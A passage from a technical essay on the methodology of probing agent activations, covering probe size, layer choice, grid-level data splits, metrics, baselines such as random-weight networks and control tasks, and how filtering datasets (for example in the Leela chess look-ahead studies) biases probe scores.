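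Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers to check whether the decoder was solving the maze itself. If it were, they argue, larger decoders should do consistently better. On activations from after the model's reasoning, accuracy at predicting the next action rose from 51% with one layer to 66% with two, but fell with four.

This check rules out less than it seems to. Larger probes can lose accuracy for ordinary reasons, and a four-layer decoder trained on only 3,000 trajectories may overfit. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models on artificial tasks, found that adding a hidden layer to a linear probe lowered one score from 0.560 to 0.525. The improvement from one layer to two is also what one would expect if the decoder did part of the computation. Even the smallest decoder has about 2.9 million weights in its compression layer alone, so the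 sweep never includes a small probe.

A sweep over probe sizes is more convincing if it starts with a linear probe and larger probes barely change the score. *Refit the Probe* reports a case where adding a hidden layer raised the score only from 0.961 to 0.969, so a weighted sum could recover almost everything the larger probe could. Researchers also test probes on control tasks with arbitrary labels and on untrained networks to measure what a probe can achieve by itself.

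### Choosing the token and the layer

Language models such as GPT-OSS-20B process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. If the prompt lists the grid row by row, the activations at a cell in row 2 cannot reflect a wall in row 4. Activations can reflect the whole board only once the model has processed the last row. Luo and colleagues read the activations at the final token of the prompt, and Arghal and colleagues read those at the three tokens that close the prompt and open the model's turn. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations comes from the text before them.

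If a model reasons in writing, a probe on activations taken after the reasoning could be picking up what the model has already stated in its output. For example, the model may have written that the goal is six moves away and that it should go up first. Activations taken before the reasoning can only contain what the network computed while processing the prompt. Luo and colleagues take all their activations before the reasoning, while Arghal and colleagues compare the two stages.

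Pooling activations from several positions into one dataset creates another shortcut for the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses activations from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict whether the model will succeed. A probe could score well there by recognising the position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate for that position. A probe trained on a maze agent could use the step number in the same way, since later steps tend to be closer to the goal.

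The last layer is often not the best one to probe. Arghal and colleagues probed layers 7, 15 and 23, and found that the map was easiest to decode at layer 15, although the goal's location was already decodable at layer 7. Accuracy had fallen by layer 23. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), probes for walls worked best at layer 2 and got worse in later layers. One plausible explanation is that later layers transform the description of the board into something more useful for choosing the next output.

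Researchers try several layers and report the best, which overstates the probe's accuracy if they choose that layer on the test data. Suppose probes at 24 layers all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the test uses 100 independent states. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best of the 24 would score about 60% on average, by luck alone. In practice, probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the effect is smaller, but it grows if the researchers also pick the best token, probe size and λ on the test data.

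The remedy is a separate validation set. Luo and colleagues divide their 1,400 maps into 1,200 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and select layers by validation error. Their layer-by-layer curves also come from the validation maps, so the peak of each curve is a slightly optimistic estimate of probe performance.

### Splitting by grid

All states of one grid share the same walls and usually the same goal. If researchers split the data at random by state, nearly every test state comes from a grid that is also in the training set, so a probe that can recognise the grid can use what it learned about that grid in training.

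In the 5×5 grid, suppose (2,2) is a test state and its four neighbours are training states. The neighbours' distances are 5, 5, 7 and 7, which average to 6, the correct label for (2,2). A probe that can identify this grid and the agent's approximate position can interpolate the answer, even if the activations contain nothing about the goal. Identifying the grid alone also helps, because the probe can then predict that grid's average distance.

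All states of a grid should go into the same data split, along with rotated and mirrored copies, at least if the probe might recognise them. The Sokoban researchers ran their agent on 3,000 levels to train the probes and on separate levels to test them. In their published code, Arghal and colleagues list single-step trajectories for training and complete episodes for testing, so successive steps of one walk do not fill the training data.

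The number of grids also determines how much evidence there is. The 3,000 Sokoban episodes yielded 106,600 training states, about 36 per episode, but states from the same episode are so similar that they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent states. Error bars computed as if every state were independent will be too narrow. Luo and colleagues use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related states and measures how much the score varies.

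### What each metric rewards

Mean absolute error is the average size of the error in moves:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |d\* − d̂|.

An error measured in moves is easy to understand, but a low one is easy to overrate because distances in a small grid do not vary much. Guessing 5 for every cell of the 5×5 grid gives an error of only 1.6 moves. Luo and colleagues also report the error after rounding each prediction to a whole number, which counts any error of less than half a move as zero.

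R-squared compares the squared errors with those of always guessing the average distance d̄:

R² = 1 − Σ (d\* − d̂)² / Σ (d\* − d̄)².

R² is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average distance and 1 for perfect predictions. It squares the errors, so a few large misses count heavily. The same typical error gives a higher R² on a dataset with a wider range of distances, so values from small and large grids are hard to compare.

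Mean absolute error and R² can favor different probes. Among the distance probes that Arghal and colleagues applied after the reasoning, the two-layer probe had a lower mean absolute error than the linear one (2.67 moves against 3.13) but also a lower R² (0.36 against 0.47). If both were tested on the same states, the two-layer probe's squared error was about 21% higher, so it was closer on average but further off on some states. Which probe is better depends on how much those larger errors matter.

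A probe can raise its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, by predicting common or constant labels. In the maze-solving transformers, some probes at the edges of the maze reached 100% by always predicting a wall, because the outer walls are always there. Luo and colleagues found that assigning each cell its most frequent label was correct for about 61% of cells but never produced a completely correct map.

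Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so every label counts equally. For each label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). In Sokoban, the agent never steps on most squares again. If 83% of squares have the label "never", a probe that always answers "never" has an accuracy of 83%. Its F1 is about 0.91 for "never" and 0 for the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.18. This is why the Sokoban researchers report macro F1. The drawback is that a rare label counts as much as a common one, even though its score is noisy because it has few test examples. Some researchers balance the labels in the training data instead, but this has side effects too.

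Top-1 ranking accuracy is the share of states in which the probe's highest-scoring action is optimal. It is unaffected by the size of the predicted values, any error that all actions share, or how the probe orders the remaining actions. Because several actions can tie for optimal, a random choice among the four directions is right 36% of the time in the 5×5 grid, rather than 25%. If the probe only ranks legal moves, as in the work of Luo and colleagues, random guessing would be right 51% of the time there.

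Arghal and colleagues score predicted plans by prefix accuracy, the share of episodes in which the first N predicted actions all match the agent's. A probe that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, has a prefix accuracy of 33% at N = 5 and 11% at N = 10. A predicted route that differs from the agent's within the first N actions counts as wrong even if it is equally short.

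## Baselines for a probe's score

In a fully visible gridworld, the board determines the distance to the goal, so a probe may recover the distance from any activations that preserve the board, even if the network learned nothing about distances during training. A high score could come from easy labels, the board, the network's architecture, the probe's fitting, or what the agent learned. Researchers separate these sources by removing one and recomputing the score.

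Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, state the problem in its most general form. If a language model gives every sentence different activations, then the activations contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does:

I(T; R) = I(T; S),

where T is the label, R the activations, S the sentence and I mutual information. Likewise, if a gridworld agent's network gives every board different activations, they contain the same total information about distance before and after training. A score is therefore informative only relative to what the same kind of probe can achieve elsewhere.

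### Chance when several actions are optimal

Ties raise the score of a random guess above 25%, by an amount that depends on the grid. Here is the number of optimal actions for each cell of an open 5×5 grid with the goal at the centre:

```
2  2  1  2  2
2  2  1  2  2
1  1  G  1  1
2  2  1  2  2
2  2  1  2  2
```

The 8 cells in the goal's row or column have one optimal action and the other 16 have two, so a uniform random guess scores

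(8 × 1/4 + 16 × 2/4) / 24 = 10/24 ≈ 41.7%.

If the guess is limited to moves that stay on the board, it scores 56.9%.

Always guessing the most common label can be a much harder baseline to beat than guessing at random. If the goal is in the top right corner, a random guess scores 41.7%, but always answering UP is correct in 20 of the 24 cells, or 83%. A probe with 80% accuracy on this dataset does worse than always answering UP.

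The chance score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the dataset stores one optimal action per state, chosen at random when several tie, and only that action counts as correct. A random guess scores 25%, and even a perfect planner averages only (8 + 16 × 1/2) / 24 = 66.7%. A score of 45% is far above chance under this rule, but barely above chance if any optimal action counts.

### Manhattan distance and coordinates

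A probe may beat chance by using the positions of the agent and the goal and ignoring the walls. The Manhattan distance also ignores walls, so it serves as a baseline for such a probe. In the 5×5 grid with a three-cell wall in front of the goal, it misestimates the number of moves to the goal by 1.14 on average, compared with 1.6 for a constant guess. An agent that always took the legal move leading to the lowest Manhattan distance, breaking ties at random, would choose an optimal action in about 65% of states.

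The baseline should be fitted to the data just as the probe is. Unfitted, the Manhattan distance has an R² of only 0.15 on that grid, because it is too low at every detour state. A linear probe that can rescale it reaches 0.47 on the same cells.

Luo and colleagues compare their probe's ranking of moves with a Manhattan ranking. Where the agent has to go around a known obstacle, the Manhattan ranking is misleading, but the probe still ranks the moves correctly. In their simulated web shop, which has no geometry, the corresponding baseline is TF-IDF, which ranks products by the distinctive words they share with the shopping instruction. Beating a heuristic rules out that heuristic as the explanation, but the probe could still be computing detours from wall information that the network has merely copied from its prompt.

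A broader version of this baseline trains the probe on the coordinates of the agent and the goal. It can learn patterns that the Manhattan formula misses, for example that routes through the middle of the board tend to need detours. If the maze is fixed, a flexible probe can also memorise it from these coordinates, so a high score on a fixed maze isn't evidence that the activations contain the walls.

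A badly chosen coordinate format can also make the baseline too easy to beat. In the open grid with the goal at the centre, a linear probe on the row and column numbers predicts the distance no better than guessing the average, because the distance grows equally in opposite directions. The same probe predicts the distance exactly when each row and column has its own indicator.

### The raw board

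One baseline gives the probe the full observation instead of the agent's activations, to test whether the probe can compute the answer by itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used this baseline with a Sokoban agent, and the probes on the agent's activations scored far higher.

The gap is partly due to patch size. A 1×1 baseline probe gets only the seven numbers that describe one square, whereas the agent's activations at that square combine information from other squares too. An untrained network of the same design would also combine information, though less usefully, so it might beat this baseline as well. Larger patches make the comparison fairer.

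How can activations beat the board at all, if they cannot contain more information? Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer with the example of an encrypted document. The encrypted and the readable version contain the same information about the document's topic, but only one is of any use to a reader without the key. They measure usable information, which depends on the family V of probes that one allows:

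I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

For a set of probes V, H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average loss, −log f(Y | R), that any probe f in V can reach when predicting the label Y from R, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without R. The usable information that R has about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R). If V contains only linear probes, a network's activations can have more usable information about distance than the board does.

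Hewitt and colleagues also point out that subtracting the baseline's score can mislead, because the activations may contain little besides the information the baseline lacks. Suppose an agent's activations in the walled 5×5 grid contained only the number of extra moves caused by the wall, which is 0, 2 or 4. A linear probe on them would have an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.47 for Manhattan distance. The difference of 0.02 would suggest that the activations add almost nothing to the baseline, even though adding the extra moves to the Manhattan distance gives the exact distance.

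Conditional probing deals with this by giving the baseline input B to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Conditional probing compares two probes. The first receives the baseline and the activations, and the second receives the baseline and zeros. In the example, the difference between their scores is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. In RoBERTa, a language model, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggested that information about parts of speech (noum, verb and so on) fades in later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the input layer fades.

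### The same network with random weights

To test whether a probe's score depends on the agent's training, researchers replace the agent's weights with random ones, record activations for the same states, and fit a new probe. The states must stay the same because an untrained agent would visit different cells, which would change the labels as well as the network. Scores vary between random networks, so it is better to test several than one.

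Probes can score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network trained to assemble molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on its activations and 0.581 on those of an untrained copy. Over all the properties tested, the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network. Yet only the trained network could produce high-reward molecules that chemists could synthesise. The paper concludes that its probes are insensitive to what training accomplished.

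A distance probe can beat the raw-board baseline even on an untrained network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why. A wide network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. The paper's simulation passed pairs of numbers through fixed random cosine functions and then through a small network. When that network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered the original pairs with an R² close to 1, whether or not the network had been trained.

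They propose also running the prediction in reverse, from the labels z to the activations f(x):

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖².

Another measure is the share of variation in the activations that the labels explain. In the simulation, it was about 0.2 for the random network. At a width of 1,024 units, it was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for one trained without it, although the ordinary R² was 1.000 for both. A low value is harder to interpret in a gridworld because an agent's activations also have to represent walls and positions. Distance might explain little of their variation even in an agent that relies on it, so the value for an untrained copy is a better reference than 1.

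*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability results in general should beat those from a randomised network, not just chance. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, all the weights of BERT, a language model, were randomised, yet a simple probe on its activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews to some extent. Random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews.

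Randomising all the weights is a blunt comparison because it removes every effect of training at once. The paper also suggests randomising single blocks or using partly trained checkpoints. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps one property of the trained weights at a time and randomises the rest. For a maze agent, one could keep the size of each layer's weights but scramble their arrangement. If the probe still scored as well, decoding the distance would not depend on the learned arrangement.

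### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels across states destroys any link between activations and distances. A probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better on held-out states than guessing from the labels' overall distribution. If it does, something in the procedure is leaking the answers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times, averages the results, and turns them into a score for regression:

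error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels) / (error on shuffled labels).

If the probe's error is 0.8 moves and the shuffled baseline's is 1.6, the relative reduction in error is 0.5. Overfitting can make the shuffled baseline worse than a constant guess, which makes the reduction look larger, so the comparison should also include a constant guess.

A complete shuffle also removes shortcuts that a researcher may want to test for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a model's written reasoning. The probe can still learn that success is more common at some positions, but it can no longer tell successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the real labels, by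 an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. In a maze, shuffling path distances among states with the same Manhattan distance would preserve their relation to Manhattan distance and remove only their link with detours.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Fully shuffled labels give a probe nothing that it could apply to new data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a random task that it can learn, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each distinct word a random tag and keep it fixed wherever the word occurs. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then compute

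selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, had an accuracy of 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words.

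For a maze, the random label has to be attached to something that occurs in both the training and the test data. A label for each complete board would not work, because with whole grids held out, no test board would recur and every probe would score at chance on the control. A label for each pair of agent cell and goal cell would work:

y_control = C(agent cell, goal cell).

Here C assigns each pair of positions one optimal-action set drawn at random from the real ones, so ties are about as common as in the real data. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on these random ones, it can memorise the actions for nearly every pair, so its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the activations contain a route around the walls.

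Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind selectivity. They argue that a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it are no different in terms of information, so one should always use the most accurate probe available. They also question penalising memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task about as well as possible.

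In place of random labels, they degrade the input. A control function c turns the activations into something simpler, such as the identity of the word without its context, and the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

For part-of-speech tags, BERT's activations had a higher estimated value than one control function in only five of eleven languages. In several languages, the estimated gain over the control was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so the probes had not extracted all the available information. The coordinates-only baseline is also a control function.

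Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. A probe's cross-entropy loss can be written as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the true distribution of labels given the activations, q is the probe's estimate of it, and KL measures how far apart they are. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned the task well. They also show that random labels and control functions have nearly the same error as measures of information, if one uses cross-entropy for both. Their experiments support this less well than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because switching between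 accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations that are about as low.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. A probe can easily memorise random tags if the activations make a word's identity easy to read. In a maze, low selectivity can mean that the probe is too powerful or that the agent's network represents positions very clearly. Running the control on an untrained copy of the network too helps distinguish these explanations.

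### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has both activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, n labels with K possible values cost n log₂ K bits. In the online version, she sends the first t₁ labels this way. Both then train the same probe on them, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

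L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(next block of labels | activations),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A correct and confident prediction costs few bits, so the total is short if the probe learns quickly.

Sending the optimal actions for 1,000 maze states, one per state, takes 2,000 bits without a probe. If the first 100 labels take 200 bits and the probe then gives the correct action a probability of 0.8 on the rest, each remaining label takes 0.32 bits and the total is about 490 bits. If a probe on another network's activations needs 500 examples to reach that probability, and labels 101 to 500 take 1 bit each, the total is about 761 bits. The two probes could still have the same final accuracy. The blocks of examples should consist of whole grids, as with any other split of the data.

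A second version, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ_i log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i).

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after fitting. The first term is the description length of the probe, and the second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

The two codes agreed closely in Voita and Titov's experiments, and they showed differences that were not clear from accuracy. At ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the input layer. With the random weights, accuracy on part-of-speech tags fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the code grew from 192 to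 294 kilobits. Description length makes comparisons more sensitive when several scores are close to 100%, but the other baselines are still needed because a probe on the raw board could also have a short code.

### What each pattern of scores supports

The comparisons below assume the same probe, the same states and whole grids held out.

| Probe's score on the trained network | What it supports |
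|---|---|
| No better than chance or the most common label | This probe found nothing at this layer. A different probe or layer still might. |
| Above chance, equal to Manhattan distance or coordinates | The activations contain something about where the agent and the goal are. There is no evidence about walls. |
| Above coordinates, equal to both the raw board and random weights | The probe can get wall information from anything that preserves the board. |
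| Above the raw board, equal to random weights | The network's architecture makes distance easier to decode. There is no evidence that training did. |
| Above random weights, equal to the raw board | Training changed what the probe can decode, but distance is no easier to decode than from the input. |
| Above both the raw board and random weights | Training put distance into a form that this probe can decode more easily. |

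If a probe scores higher on a trained network's activations than on an untrained copy's, but only as high as on the raw board, the result is easy to over-interpret. Training may have taught the network to pass the board through its layers intact, where random weights would have scrambled it, so the probe does the same work on the activations as on the board. In a toy crafting game, probes on an agent's activations also did no better than probes on its observation. Conditional probing is the natural next step, because the activations and the board can give the probe different information even when the scores are equal. If adding the trained network's activations to the raw board improves the prediction, and adding the untrained copy's activations does not, then training has contributed something that the probe could not get from the board.

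## How filtering the dataset changes the result

A probe's score is an average over the states in the test set, so dropping some of those states can change the score even if the agent, the probe and the labels stay the same. It also changes what the score measures. For example, if researchers keep only the states where the agent found the best action, the score measures how well the probe predicts the best action in those states, rather than in all states. Papers often mention such filtering only in a footnote or an appendix.

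### On-policy and enumerated states

Researchers affect which states the dataset contains before they apply any explicit filter, when they choose whether to collect on-policy states or enumerate every open cell.

On the 5×5 grid with the three-cell wall in front of the goal, an agent that always moves optimally makes 99 moves in total if it starts once from each of the 21 cells other than the goal. This gives 99 on-policy states. Every episode ends beside the goal, so most of these states are close to it. Of the 99, 72 are at most four moves away, compared with 8 of the 21 enumerated cells. Detour states make up 43% of the enumerated cells but at most 21% of the on-policy states.

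A fixed starting cell makes this problem worse. If the agent always starts at (3,1), eight moves from the goal, its distance after t moves is 8 − t. A probe could then read the exact distance from a network that only counted its steps and had no information about the goal. A recurrent network could keep such a count, and so could a language model that receives a record of its moves.

Enumeration breaks the link between steps and distance, but it can put the agent in places it would never go. If the agent has memory, enumeration also requires choosing what that memory should contain. The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* carries activations over from one move to the next, so its activations on a square depend on how it got there. That paper uses on-policy states, which come with a real history. The network in *Understanding and Controlling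 a Maze-Solving Policy Network* has no memory, so that paper places the mouse at every position in a maze and draws the resulting policy as a field of arrows.

### Successful episodes, loops and long runs

Dropping failed episodes can change the result. These episodes may consist largely of aimless moves, but an agent can also fail while following a consistent rule. For example, an agent could always take the legal move with the lowest Manhattan distance and break ties at random. In the 5×5 grid, this agent never escapes once it enters the area to the left of the wall in rows 2 to 4. To get out, it would have to move up from row 2 or down from row 4, but a move with a lower Manhattan distance is always available there.

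The agent's successful episodes contain no detour states, so the Manhattan distance equals the true distance in all 12 states that can occur in them. A probe that reads the Manhattan distance from this agent therefore makes no errors there, but its average error over all 21 states is 1.14 moves. A researcher who kept only successful episodes would conclude that the agent represents exact path lengths, when it has no information about detours.

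Limits on episode length have a milder effect. Arghal and colleagues stopped their evaluation episodes at 1.5 times the optimal length, to filter out cases where the model was stuck moving back and forth. Each wrong step into an open cell adds two moves, because the agent has to make up the lost distance. With an optimal length of 6, the agent has 9 moves and can still reach the goal after one such error. With an optimal length of 20, it can make five. The cap limits how often loops repeat in the data but doesn't remove them. Without it, an agent that moved between two cells for 100 moves could contribute 100 nearly identical examples.

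Removing loops entirely is riskier because it deletes errors, which researchers need to distinguish the agent's choice from the best action. When an agent moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells on a fully visible board, one direction reduces the distance to the goal and the other increases it, so exactly half of the moves in the loop are errors.

The filter would also remove more episodes from some agents than from others. Luo and colleagues counted the episodes in which a model went back and forth between the same two actions at least twice. This happened in 81.2% of episodes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and in 32.5% with GPT-OSS-20B. If they had dropped these episodes, they would have compared the least repetitive fifth or so of Qwen's episodes with about two thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's. A less drastic way to handle repetition is to keep each state of a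 grid only once, or to give repeated states less weight.

### When the best action and the chosen action are one label

The most serious problem arises when researchers keep only the states in which the agent acted optimally. If each of these states has only one optimal action, the oracle's label always matches the agent's choice.

If the filter keeps only states where the agent chose a best action, a probe can score 100% by reading the agent's choice from late activations. These states can't be used to test whether the activations also encode the best action separately. Including states with several best actions doesn't help, because the agent's choice still counts as correct.

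The two labels, the agent's choice and the best action, differ only in states where the agent errs. Suppose an agent acts optimally in 97% of 1,000 test states. Scored against the best action, a probe that reads the agent's choice perfectly gets 97%, and one that reads the best action perfectly gets 100%. That difference comes from only 30 states, and an accuracy of 50% measured on 30 independent states has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Counting the errors before running the probe shows whether harder grids are needed to produce more of them. In the data of Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B made no errors on grids without inner walls, so adding more states from those grids would not help separate the labels. On the densest mazes, a third of its moves were suboptimal.

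For each error, researchers can check whether the probe predicted the optimal action, the chosen action or something else. Luo and colleagues recorded whether the model and the probe were each right in the same state. In 34% to 58% of their grid states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one, which a probe that only read out the model's choice could not do.

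The corresponding share in their simulated web shop was 40% to 44%, but this covers only a filtered set of states. At each candidate state they sampled the model's action 48 times and kept the state only if the samples included at least one product other than the model's preferred one. If the model gives its preferred product a probability of 90%, and the rest goes to other valid products, the state is almost certain to be kept. At 99% it is kept 38% of the time, and at 99.9% only 5% of the time. The dataset therefore overrepresents states where the model's choice varied between samples, and mistakes are likely to be more common there. They also dropped pairs of products with equal estimated value, where neither choice would have been a mistake. The share across all clicks is probably lower for both reasons.

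### The chess puzzles

An influential study of look-ahead in chess shows how several filters work together. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which proposes a move from a single look at the board. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. They then dropped a puzzle if any of these conditions held:

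- A much smaller network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Such puzzles may be solvable by simple heuristics.
- Leela gave less than 50% probability to any of the player's correct moves.
- The small network gave less than 50% probability to the opponent's expected reply. In such puzzles the continuation may not be forced, so there may be no single third move to predict.

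About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. Because of the condition on Leela's own moves, its top choice is the best move in every one of them. The researchers imposed this condition because there is little reason to expect Leela's activations to contain the solution to a puzzle it fails to solve. However, on these puzzles a probe for the first move could not distinguish the best move from Leela's output.

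Jenner and colleagues avoided this by predicting the third move, which the player makes after the opponent's reply. The probe found the target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, and it could not have done so just by reading the move Leela was about to make. However, the filter also requires Leela to favour the correct third move when that position arises, so "the best third move" and "the third move Leela would make" are identical throughout the dataset. The probe's success is good evidence that the activations contain information about a future move, but it can't show whether that information comes from calculating the best line or from predicting what Leela itself would play.

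The filters also unintentionally changed the mix of puzzles. In 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Filtering raised this share to 83%. The results were weaker on the other puzzles, so the filtered average is higher than it would be with the original mix. For example, a probe that was 95% accurate on puzzles with a shared square and 75% accurate on the rest would average 92% on the filtered mix and 84% on the original one.

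They noticed the shift and reported both groups separately. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later divided puzzles into more sets and found that the importance of future-move squares depended strongly on the set. An average over a filtered collection can hide much of this variation.

In a second follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They passed activations from intermediate layers through Leela's output head to see which move the network would have made at each layer. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten, the correct move appeared at an intermediate layer but the final output was a different move. Applying the earlier study's criteria gave them 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones.

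Probes predicted the third move with up to 90% accuracy on the solved puzzles and up to 79% on the forgotten ones. Comparing these two sets is close to comparing results with and without the filter on correct answers. The effect persists on the forgotten puzzles, where the network is about to play a different first move but its activations still contain the continuation of the correct one.

Part of the 11-point drop probably has nothing to do with what Leela learned, because probes on randomly initialised networks were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles. Errors tend to occur in unusual positions, which can be harder for any probe. Forgotten puzzles are also not a fair sample of Leela's errors, because Sandmann and colleagues required the correct first move to have appeared at an intermediate layer, and required Leela to give more than 50% probability to the player's later moves once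 the earlier ones had been made. The 79% is therefore weak evidence about puzzles that Leela never solved at any layer.

### Ties, detours and rival goals

Filters that depend only on the board and the oracle don't select for the agent's success, but they can still skew the dataset. The 5×5 grid has 21 states. One filter keeps the 9 detour states, where walls matter, and another keeps the 14 states with a unique optimal action, to avoid ambiguous labels. Only two states, (2,3) and (4,3), pass both filters. All seven tied states lie to the left of the wall, so removing ties also removes seven of the nine detour states.

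The table below shows how often three simple strategies choose an optimal action in the remaining states. The agent that got stuck behind the wall followed the Manhattan strategy.

| States kept | Number | Random guess | Always RIGHT | Manhattan strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 36% | 67% | 65% |
| Detour states | 9 | 50% | 67% | 52% |
| Unique optimal action | 14 | 25% | 57% | 64% |
| Both filters | 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

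On the states with a unique optimal action, a probe accuracy of 60% would be well above a random guess but below the Manhattan strategy. On the detour states, it would be above the Manhattan strategy but not above always answering RIGHT. The Manhattan strategy fails on both of the states that pass both filters, which makes them valuable, but a researcher would need many grids to collect enough of them. They are also useless for a distance probe, because both are five moves from the goal and so have the same label.

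Dropping ties has a different effect in an open room. With the goal at the centre of an open 5×5 grid, only the 8 states in the goal's row or column remain, so the probe is never tested on states where the agent must move both vertically and horizontally to reach the goal.

In their test of the whole distance map, Luo and colleagues scored detour cells separately but kept the easy cells, so readers can see both results. They chose which layers to highlight by validation error on detour cells, so the choice of layer favours the harder cells.

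They also excluded off-board moves, which have no distance, from their action labels. Training therefore never constrains the probe's output for these moves, so it can be anything. When they later used the probe to guide a model's moves, they had to replace any proposed move off the board or into a known obstacle with the best-scoring valid move.

If the question is which of two goals an agent pursues, the useful states are those where the goals demand different actions:

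A\*(s, g₁) ∩ A\*(s, g₂) = ∅.

States where the old and new goal positions share no optimal action can be rare. In the walled 5×5 grid where a researcher has moved the goal object from (3,5) to the corner (5,5), only two of the 20 other open cells qualify, (2,3) and (4,5). In both, the optimal action is DOWN for reaching the object and UP for reaching the old cell. A probe that always predicted DOWN would match the object's labels perfectly on these two states, so the researcher also needs layouts in which the directions are reversed.

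*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* applies a filter of this kind to whole mazes. In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top right corner, so an agent heading for the corner gets the cheese anyway. Including these mazes would have added successes that aren't evidence of the agent's preference. The researchers therefore built their statistical model of the agent's choice only from mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 69.1% accurate. Their model was 83.3% accurate.

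Researchers who alter activations filter pairs of grids in a similar way. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept a pair only if the two optimal-action sets did not overlap and the model acted optimally on both grids. Because the sets do not overlap, an intervention that transfers the relevant information from one grid to the other has to change the action. Requiring the model to act optimally keeps poor navigation from confusing the result, but limits the test to situations that the model already handles. This is reasonable for an intervention, but for a probe it would make the best action and the chosen action the same label again.

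Luo and colleagues paired prompts in which one cell was blocked with prompts in which it was free, and kept the pairs where blocking the cell changed the remaining distance for at least one other move. The findings from these pairs apply to walls that affect the route and may not hold for other walls.

### A narrower range of distances

For the same prediction error, R² is lower when the distances vary less, so a filter that removes distant or nearby states can lower R² without making the probe less accurate.

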